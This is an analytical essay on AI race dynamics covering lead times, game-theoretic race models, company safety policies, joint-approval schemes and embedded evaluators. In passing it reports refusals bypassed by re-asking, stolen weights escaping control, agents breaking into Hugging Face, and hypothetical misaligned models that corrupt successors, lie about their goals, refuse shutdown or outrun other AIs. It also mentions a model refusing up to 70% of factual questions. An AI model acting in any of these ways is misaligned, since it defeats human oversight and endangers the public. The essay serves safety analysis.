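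Anthropic's lead was probably longer than a month. Its partners were already using Mythos Preview before the announcement, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly when GPT-5.5 reached the same level. Ten attempts are also too few for a close comparison. A system that completes the attack 30% of the time would complete it two times or fewer in about 38% of ten-attempt tests.

AISI later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no system had finished before. Anthropic had a better version by then, but OpenAI had still matched the one that Anthropic announced in April.

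The open-weight developers took longer. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, about three months after Anthropic's announcement, and published its weights afterwards. TechInformed reported that the model completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, which is far from reliable. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, judged Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest closed systems, both in this attack and at writing code that exploits vulnerabilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

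Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern on a benchmark called CyScenarioBench. Every publicly tested system scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed systems solved their first tasks early in 2026, and Kimi K3 had done so by the time of the report. The closed systems still did clearly better on the hardest tests. The gap in basic knowledge was smaller, so their advantage apparently came from being more reliable over a long operation.

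The tests of Kimi K3 suggest that, in July, holding Mythos Preview back still helped keep criminals from getting a system that reliably takes over a network on its own. The delay may have done little to keep them from getting some useful help, and some people think it was already pointless. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that freely available systems are now extremely useful for carrying out several kinds of cyberattack, which can be true even though those systems are much weaker than Mythos Preview.

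### From being able to launch to launching

This last disagreement shows why lead time can make waiting look safer than it is. Lead time measures how long others need to match the leader, but the hazard depends on how long they need to build something dangerous. If the candidate is far above the level at which a system could cause a catastrophe, outsiders will pass that level well before they match the candidate, and some may have passed it before the wait began. This raises the hazard most for the best teams, because their candidates are the furthest above the threshold.

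Most of the other corrections lower it. A developer that can build a dangerous system may decide not to launch it. The speed of GPT-5.5's release is poor evidence of how a developer would act in that case, since OpenAI presumably did not expect the model to cause a catastrophe. A company might behave differently if its own staff considered a system a threat to everyone, especially if the participating teams had shared what their checks found. But the outsiders include anyone who would launch because they did not believe the warning. Sotala worries that competition favours such people. If the first effective AI lets its owner dominate everyone slower, more careful developers may never get to deploy theirs.

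The cost of computing power also lowers the estimate, but mainly before anyone publishes the weights. Few organisations can afford to train a leading system, but running one is far cheaper. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A catastrophic system might need much more hardware than these attempts did to do its damage, but the cost of running a single copy would not keep many people from starting it.

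A careful follower lowers the hazard too, because fewer of its launches will be unsafe. But if it publishes the weights, other people can remove the safeguards it trained in. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. (A thief who steals the weights of a closed system can escape the developer's control in the same way, without waiting for anyone to catch up.)

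Who catches up can therefore matter more than exactly when they do. In the invented example, suppose the participating teams have a six-month lead and wait nine months. If outside developers catch up gradually, as in the table, the cumulative risk is about 10%. If someone instead publishes the weights of an equally capable system in month six, and ten groups that download it each have a 1% monthly chance of launching it in an unsafe form, the risk is about 28%.

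## Why a participating team might launch early on purpose

A team that has agreed to wait still has a candidate and the means to launch it. It might knowingly break the agreement before the checks are finished because it would rather take the risk than let a rival win. It might also mistakenly conclude from the checks so far that its candidate is safe. Trust between rivals helps with the first problem, but it doesn't correct a team's mistake about its own system.

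### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the first problem, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

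Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, the outcome is worth 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. (Elithrion, who could tolerate a god-emperor, would presumably have a low e.)

μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which makes up the whole difference between the least and most capable teams if μ is 1, but only a tenth of it if μ is 10. For teams that already have candidates, s corresponds roughly to the share of the checking they finish before they launch.

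Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. This could happen because researchers may know what staff and computers they have without knowing how hard the problem is. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues find that s by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

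If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, the result changes only if the team's capability is less than ε below its best rival's. The chance of that is ε/μ, however many rivals there are. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × 1 instead of s × (1 − e), a gain of se. The expected benefit of lowering safety is therefore εse/μ.

The cost comes in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. In those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. The benefit equals the cost when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). The chance of a disaster is then

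1 − μ/(en), if μ is less than en

and zero if μ is en or more, because the teams then choose complete safety. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. If the leader's safety is s, the second team would have to accept a safety of s − Δ to overtake it, which is also what winning would be worth to the second team. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. If Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, and its AI causes a disaster 60% of the time. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is no greater than e. At e = 1 and μ =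 1, that is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity e | Range of capability μ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
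| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

### Why knowing more can be worse

The third row shows the effect of information most clearly. When two ignorant teams have e = 1 and μ = 2, the typical gap between them is so large that neither expects to gain by reducing safety, and both choose complete safety. If they can see each other's capabilities, they respond to the actual gap. In three out of four races that gap is less than 1, and the leader gives up some safety to stay ahead. Races with a bigger gap can't make up for this, because a team cannot be more than completely safe.

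In the model, ignorance is always at least as safe as knowledge, but knowing more is sometimes safer than knowing a little. In the fourth row, two teams with moderate enmity are safer when each knows both teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

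Extra teams usually raise the risk. The exception is in the last two rows, where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams cut corners then, since a strong team expects to win without doing so. Five teams are less likely than two to all be weak, so a weak team is less likely to win, and the risk falls from 3% to about 1%. If the teams know one another's capabilities, adding three more raises the risk, because the top two are then more likely to be close in capability.

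The information result complicates the plan in the 2013 comment, because the teams cannot check one another's systems without learning how capable the others are. Public rankings such as Epoch AI's already reveal a good deal about capabilities. Mutual checking could make the race more dangerous unless it also reduces enmity or binds the teams to a level of safety they wouldn't choose alone. Armstrong and colleagues allow for such binding agreements, which move teams away from the equilibrium.

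A real precaution gives some idea of how much safety measures slow a developer. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI introduced new monitoring of its systems in August 2026, with a computing overhead of about 20%. If that means a fifth more computing for the same result, and training efficiency triples every year, the overhead sets a developer back by about two months. That delay would use up most of a three-month lead but only a small part of a two-year one.

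### A risk without a clock

Each of these percentages is the chance that the race ends in disaster, whether it takes one year or thirty, rather than a monthly hazard. If the 50% risk for two teams were spread evenly over two years, the hazard would be about 2.9% a month, and over ten years it would be about 0.6%. The model gives no reason to choose either figure or to spread the risk evenly, since disaster happens only when a team finishes. It can explain why a team would be tempted to skip checks, but nobody can use it to estimate the monthly hazard of early launches, which the worked example assumed was 0.1%.

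The model also assumes that each team chooses its level of safety only once. A company might become much more careful when its leaders see that their system could kill people, or cut corners only when a rival announces something. The model also leaves out reputation. A developer known for accidents may lose customers and staff, which gives it a selfish reason for caution. Armstrong and colleagues mention several possible refinements, including a process that unfolds over time, levels of enmity that vary between teams, and imprecise information about capability.

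Later researchers included some of these in their models. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) describes a race of many rounds in which teams copy strategies that have worked for others. A team that ignores safety moves k times as fast but has a probability r of losing everything it has gained. Suppose two teams are racing for a prize so large that nothing else matters. If both are careful, they share it. If both ignore safety, they share it k times sooner, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − r. Two careful teams therefore do better than two that ignore safety if r is above 1 − 1/k.

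A hasty team beats a careful one to the whole prize. Because of this temptation, caution tends to spread only if the risk r is above 1 − 1/(3k). If skipping precautions makes a team one and a half times as fast (k = 1.5), that threshold is 78%. Above it, the danger is enough to make the teams careful without outside pressure. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if both were careful but tend to end up hasty. In a long race, income earned along the way counts for more and the final prize for less, so the temptation changes again.

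In this model the loss falls on the team that took the risk, but a catastrophe caused by an unsafe AI would harm everybody. A risk well below 33% could therefore suit two hasty teams and still be terrible for the rest of the world. The model also includes time, but measures it in rounds of development, and nobody knows how many months a round would last.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager changed the other part of the original model, so that a slight lead makes a state more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. Information then leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, and to take more risks if they discover they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. The earlier warning about information therefore holds for close, winner-take-all races,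 but not in general.

### When a team believes its system is safe

A team can also launch early without wanting to beat anyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examined groups whose members all want what is best for everyone but judge separately whether an action is a good idea. If any member can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for the group. They called this the *unilateralist's curse*, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the object's value.

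Suppose five teams each have an unsafe candidate, and each team independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly judging its own to be safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one team will launch an unsafe AI, even though none of them is reckless. With ten teams, the chance would be 65%.

These figures assume that every candidate is unsafe. If each has an even chance of being safe, the risk with five teams drops to about 23%. It drops further if the teams make the same mistakes. Five teams that run the same test and trust it completely will all be right or all be wrong, so the chance of an unsafe launch is 10% again. Real teams probably share some mistakes but not all, as in Scher's comparison with an urn.

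Unlike the race in *Racing to the Precipice*, this problem clearly gets worse with time, because a team that decides to wait in March can reconsider in June. If each of the five teams made an independent judgement every quarter, the chance of at least one mistake within a year would be 88%. That is an upper extreme, because a team's second judgement relies on most of the evidence behind its first. But new managers or changed tests can still lead a team to a different decision, and it only has to decide to launch once.

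Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested three ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. The members can pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they cannot talk, each can allow for the fact that its judgement matters only when the others hold back, and that their holding back is a sign it may be too optimistic. Or a member can defer to the group, for example by following the majority or an authority, even when it still disagrees.

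Under the second remedy, for five teams to run a joint risk of 10%, each must cut its own chance of a mistake from 10% to about 2%. A team can do this by requiring a higher test score, but it will then reject more safe candidates as well. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve, and safe candidates score on average two standard deviations higher than unsafe ones. Then 76% of safe candidates would pass at the old pass mark, but only 49% would at the new one. Each safe candidate that fails stays off for longer, while the outside hazard continues.

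When teams talk, four of them may simply adopt the opinion of a fifth that knows much more, as the 2013 commenter feared, so that what look like five independent judgements are really one. Deference can also take the decision away from a candidate's developer, who usually knows it best. Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem to letting any team launch alone, because the most pessimistic team then decides instead of the most optimistic.

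The biggest objection to a waiting agreement is that all three remedies work only on people who accept them. A third party that thinks its system is safe hasn't promised to consult anyone. A participating team might also defer sincerely for months, then decide that the others are objecting for commercial reasons and stop treating their disagreement as evidence about safety.

In practice the two causes of an early launch are hard to separate, because people who want to win may find it easier to believe that their system is safe. Teams can also race without enmity or selfishness if they misjudge how they compare with each other. Suppose a company thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 30%. It will want to launch first even if it doesn't care who gets the credit, and its rival may think the same about its own system.

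### Promises that depend on competitors

Companies have written something close to this reasoning into their safety policies. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its systems reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. As late as March 2025, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

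Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, changed this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the text current since July, separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists what it will do in three situations that involve competitors.

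If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If there is instead strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is about to have, such a model can make a strong safety argument of its own, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can. If a single competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily wait.

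Roughly, "highly capable" means that the model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

The first commitment resembles the model with public information, in which the leader's safety grows with its lead. This commitment also needs clear evidence that nobody else is close, which would be hard to get. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* covered a November 2026 announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and reported his view that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second commitment fails if even one relevant competitor is careless or cannot show that it is careful.

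If a rival is two months behind and has poor safeguards, neither promise to delay applies, though this is when waiting teams would most need one. Anthropic might still wait. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and in its current policy it states that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. But that leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time, under the pressure that the race model describes.

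Anthropic reasoned that a promise by one company can make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

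The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers aspirational goals. He was not at Anthropic when it made them. A company may have good reasons to drop a promise, but its partners in a joint wait would then have less reason to rely on its next one. A team that doubts its partners will wait has more reason to launch first.

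The new policy makes it harder to use competition as a casual excuse. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' systems are dangerous anyway, it has to analyse how its protections compare with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. These steps would slow a rash decision but wouldn't stop one that everybody at the company believed in.

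Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has a narrower clause. A system that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. But OpenAI may lower these requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released such a system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", admit the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

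OpenAI's reason is that a careless release elsewhere raises the danger for everyone and limits what its own safeguards can achieve. This is true of some harms: if criminals can already download a system that helps them break into networks, refusing them the same help protects fewer people. The argument is weak for a system that might escape its developer's control, because each launch is another draw from Scher's urn. After five draws at 5% each, a sixth adds less than four percentage points to the total risk. That increase might look small, but the first developer could also have called its 5% small.

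When OpenAI published this version, Fortune (2025) reported that some AI safety and security experts praised its clearer risk categories and its attention to systems that might copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others voiced concern. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk.

The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. It was still using the existing version on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

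Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended its protections to the whole industry, since one company's precautions may do little for society if others don't take them, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on what other developers did. If several companies each wait for the others to go first, none will adopt the protections, even if all of them are sincere.

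### What companies gave up in late 2026

The policies set out the minimum that companies promise, and companies have sometimes done more than that recently. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow its releases. GPT-6.1 Astra is fairly close to a candidate in a waiting window, since OpenAI had a working system and decided not to release it.

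Anthropic's delay in November was different because it postponed the first stage of training for its next model, by at least six weeks. Amodei said this wasn't a response to any particular incident. A model that doesn't exist yet can't be launched early, so the delay meant Anthropic would reach the waiting window later, but it didn't test whether the company would stay in it. Anthropic also continued smaller research projects, which, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei expected to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

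Even so, losing six weeks matters to a company whose rivals are a few months away. Investors didn't seem to mind, though they may have been reacting to other news. Anthropic's shares, which had been on the market for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is very weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors always punish caution.

Amodei also wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. His position is therefore compatible with delays short enough to preserve a lead, and with a full stop if the danger is clear. The decision is harder when the wait would be long, the danger is uncertain and a rival is close behind.

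A promise that lapses when a rival catches up also increases the risk during the wait. The worked example gave each of four participating teams a constant 0.1% monthly chance of an early, unsafe launch. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month wait, that brings the cumulative risk to 23%. If the arrival of outsiders in month six instead releases the teams from their promises, and each team's monthly chance rises to 0.5% (half that of an outsider, because of the checks the team has already done), the cumulative risk becomes 30%. These inputs are also invented, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on them, because the teams' restraint weakens just as the risk from outsiders starts to rise.

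## Joint approval before activation

Under the plan in the 2013 comment, nobody turns on an AI until every team thinks it is safe, so each team has a veto. An unsafe AI is very unlikely to get every team's approval, but a safe one may also have trouble getting it.

Suppose five reviewers, one from each team, must all approve a candidate before it is activated. They judge independently, and each is wrong 10% of the time, whether the candidate is safe or unsafe. The probability that all five approve an unsafe candidate is 0.1^5, or 0.001%. The probability that all five approve a safe one is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the teams refuse a safe candidate 41% of the time.

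If each round of review takes two months, and the result of one round doesn't affect the next, a safe candidate needs 1/0.59 rounds on average, or about 3.4 months. About 7% of safe candidates would still be waiting after six months. Stricter approval lowers the transition risk, but it leaves everyone exposed for longer to developers outside the agreement.

The table compares the veto with looser rules. Its last column uses a constant hazard of 2.3% a month, the starting figure in the worked example.

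| Approvals needed | Unsafe candidate passes a round | Safe candidate fails a round | Average wait for a safe candidate | Risk of an unsafe launch during that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 2.0 months | 4.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 2.0 months | 4.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% | 2.2 months | 4.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 3.4 months | 7.4% |

### Majority or veto

Requiring four approvals instead of three makes an unsafe candidate almost twenty times less likely to pass and adds only about five days to the average wait. Requiring a fifth adds more than a month. The risk that someone else switches on an unsafe AI in the meantime rises by 2.5 percentage points, while the unsafe candidate's chance of passing falls by less than 0.05 points.

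The best rule also depends on what share of candidates are unsafe. If half are, 0.9% of the candidates that win a majority will be unsafe. If safe AI is so hard to build that nine in ten candidates are unsafe, the figure rises to 7%, which is probably too high for anyone to accept. Requiring four approvals would reduce it to below 0.5%, and requiring five would reduce it to 0.015%.

A veto also protects better against a team that keeps resubmitting the same candidate. Over six independent rounds in a year, an unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of winning a majority at least once, but a 0.006% chance of winning all five votes in any round.

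Real rounds are not independent, though, because a reviewer with a mistaken objection in March will probably still have it in May unless somebody finds new evidence or changes the test. Persistent objections would make the average wait longer than 3.4 months. If no reviewer ever changed their mind, 41% of safe candidates would never pass.

Reviewers may also reject a candidate in order to hold back a competitor. If each of the four teams that didn't build the candidate does this in a tenth of rounds, the average wait rises to 5.2 months. The 2013 plan reduces this temptation because all the teams launch together, so a team gains less by delaying a rival. A majority rule reduces it further, since one team alone can't block a launch.

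### When the reviewers are wrong together

All these figures depend on the reviewers making mistakes independently of one another. The 2013 commenter worried that most teams might instead accept whatever the most competent team submitted.

A weaker team may have a good reason to defer to the strongest one. If it is wrong 10% of the time and the strongest team only 2%, it will be right more often by copying. But if all four weaker teams do this, an unsafe candidate has a 2% chance of passing, whereas five independent judgements would reduce the chance to 0.0002%. The problem is worse when the strongest team built the candidate, because the other teams are copying the builder's opinion of its own work.

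Partial deference also makes joint approval much less safe. Suppose all five teams are equally reliable again, but each of the other four copies the leader half the time. An unsafe candidate's chance of passing rises from 0.001% to 0.9%. The process may seem to be working better, because the teams refuse a safe candidate only 27% of the time and so approve one sooner. The teams could reduce the problem by writing down their verdicts before seeing anyone else's.

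Teams that never copy each other can still make the same mistake. Suppose each reviewer is still wrong 10% of the time, but in 1% of cases all five are wrong for the same reason, perhaps because they use the same faulty test. An unsafe candidate then has a 1% chance of unanimous approval, a thousand times what it would be if their errors were independent. If nine candidates in ten are unsafe, about 13% of the approved ones will be unsafe. Adding a sixth or seventh reviewer who uses the same test would hardly reduce the risk.

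In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, which gives some idea of how much two developers' tests overlap. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. A Claude-based agent held thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models, and Claude Opus 4 scored the models' behaviour. The conversations started from a set of 250 prompts that Bowman and colleagues call fairly arbitrary, and the scores depended heavily on what those prompts covered.

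OpenAI (2025) found that many of Anthropic's tests closely matched its own research priorities. Others covered less familiar topics, such as whether a model would report its operator's wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic therefore contributed something new, though less than a fully independent reviewer would have.

A borrowed test can also be too easy, as OpenAI's half of the exercise shows. In one test, OpenAI replayed attacks that people had devised against its own models. The Claude models resisted them better than OpenAI's o3 did. OpenAI had expected this because the attacks targeted its own models' weaknesses. If five teams all adopted one team's test, the other four teams' candidates might pass too easily.

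Both companies tested models that were already public, so the exercise didn't test joint approval, and neither company could have blocked a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, after the testing and before the two companies published their findings on 27 August, and the exercise gave Anthropic no say in the release. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that required access to the models' private reasoning, and its tools didn't work with OpenAI's o3-pro.

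### Goals that do not quite match

The commenter also worried that small differences between the AIs' goals might cause every launch to end in a shutdown, since one incompatible pair is enough to stop all the AIs.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of teams. Two AIs make one pair, and five make ten. If each pair has an independent 10% chance of looking incompatible, five AIs will shut down 65% of the time. The teams would need almost three launches on average to get past this step. If they have to repeat the approval process before each launch, and each approval takes 3.4 months, the whole plan takes nearly ten months on average.

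The systems that Anthropic and OpenAI tested in 2025 differed enough to fail a strict comparison. In OpenAI's tests of factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with clearly harmful requests. Claude Opus 4 was the most likely to report wrongdoing. Yet Bowman and colleagues considered none of the models "egregiously misaligned".

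A workable comparison would have to ignore most differences of this kind. Two AIs might disagree about when to refuse a question and still both let people correct them. But the comparison can't ignore every small difference, because the most important one could be among them. An AI that serves everyone and an AI that serves its builders might behave alike in almost every test.

If the teams compare goals only after launch, an unsafe AI may already be running, and it may lie about its goals or refuse to shut down. The teams could instead give all the candidates the same difficult cases during the review and look for answers that diverge. Resolving a disagreement would then take some extra review time, but the teams wouldn't depend on an unsafe system to cooperate in its own shutdown. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the goals were good, since the teams may all have made the same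 mistake.

### Reviewers inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving such access by 15 October.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except that they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on biological and chemical weapons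 in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs approval before it publishes.

Anthropic chooses its own reviewers. Accenture, the first evaluator it named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant commercial ties of this kind should serve as a reviewer.

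OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Goodfire will examine the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce has the task most relevant to shared blind spots. Its staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

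These terms are narrower than the September promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi, who also criticised Anthropic's revised policy.)

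The terms are still better than OpenAI's earlier ones. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had the final say over which findings from evaluators appeared in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Under the new terms, Apollo Research will publish its own reports, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

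Staff may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, and that two of them think they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

Outside reviewers often depend on the developer for evidence too. METR based an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report partly on documents and interviews that Anthropic provided. When METR and another non-profit investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the researchers had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. If several teams of reviewers relied on the same AI to read a candidate's records, they would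 probably miss some of the same things.

The announced rights cover what evaluators can see and publish, while the decision to launch seems to remain with each company. A damaging report might persuade a company to wait but could not force it to. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the reviews "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in the companies' decisions.

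Having evaluators work inside the company solves one problem with the 2013 plan, which is that the check comes just before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise earlier, while a company is still using the model internally. A misaligned model might, for example, try to corrupt its successor. Because activation is gradual, an approval rule that covers only the public release leaves out the training runs, internal tests and internal use that precede it.

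### A board that one partner went around

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint body to review AI systems before release. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, a New Yorker investigation found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without that body's approval and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, learned of the test informally after a board meeting in which Altman hadn't mentioned it.

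Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the tests, then confirmed it after the New Yorker published its investigation. Fortune (2023) provides some support for the account of an early test, reporting that users in India had apparently come across the Bing chatbot months before a journalist's disturbing conversation with it made the news. The claim that Microsoft bypassed the safety board rests on the New Yorker's reporting.

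The board could formally block a launch, but Microsoft had the model and a search engine to put it in, so it didn't need anyone's cooperation. GPT-4 didn't cause a catastrophe, but the same weakness would matter a great deal with a more dangerous system. In the example with five reviewers, if the builder can ignore the other four, only the builder's review counts, and an unsafe candidate's chance of activation returns to 10%.

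The 2013 plan has this weakness too, because every team keeps its own candidate and can switch it on. A real veto would require a physical or technical barrier, such as splitting the key to the encrypted weights so that nobody could run the candidate without every team's share. The builder would also have to keep no other copy, which would be hard for the other teams to confirm.

### Releasing several designs at once

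Developers who expect a careless rival to launch within a year may not have time to reach agreement. They could choose their best design and spend the remaining time making it safer, or they could release several designs and hope that the safe ones keep the others under control.

Suppose each of five designs has an independent 10% chance of being unsafe. Releasing one carries a 10% risk. If any unsafe AI can cause a catastrophe whatever the others do, releasing all five raises the risk to 41%. If a majority of safe AIs can always restrain the rest, the risk falls to 0.86%. The probabilities match those in the voting table, but the AIs now have to stop an unsafe one that is already running, which is much harder than refusing to approve it. A safe majority would have to succeed at least 77% of the time for releasing five designs to be safer than releasing one.

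The safe AIs' chances of stopping an unsafe one depend mostly on how fast AIs can improve. If they improve slowly and can watch each other, the safe ones might notice when one starts to pull ahead and act together while they are still almost as capable. If an AI can improve itself faster than the others can analyse the changes, the first one to try may get too far ahead to stop. In that case, releasing more designs only makes it more likely that one of them will try.

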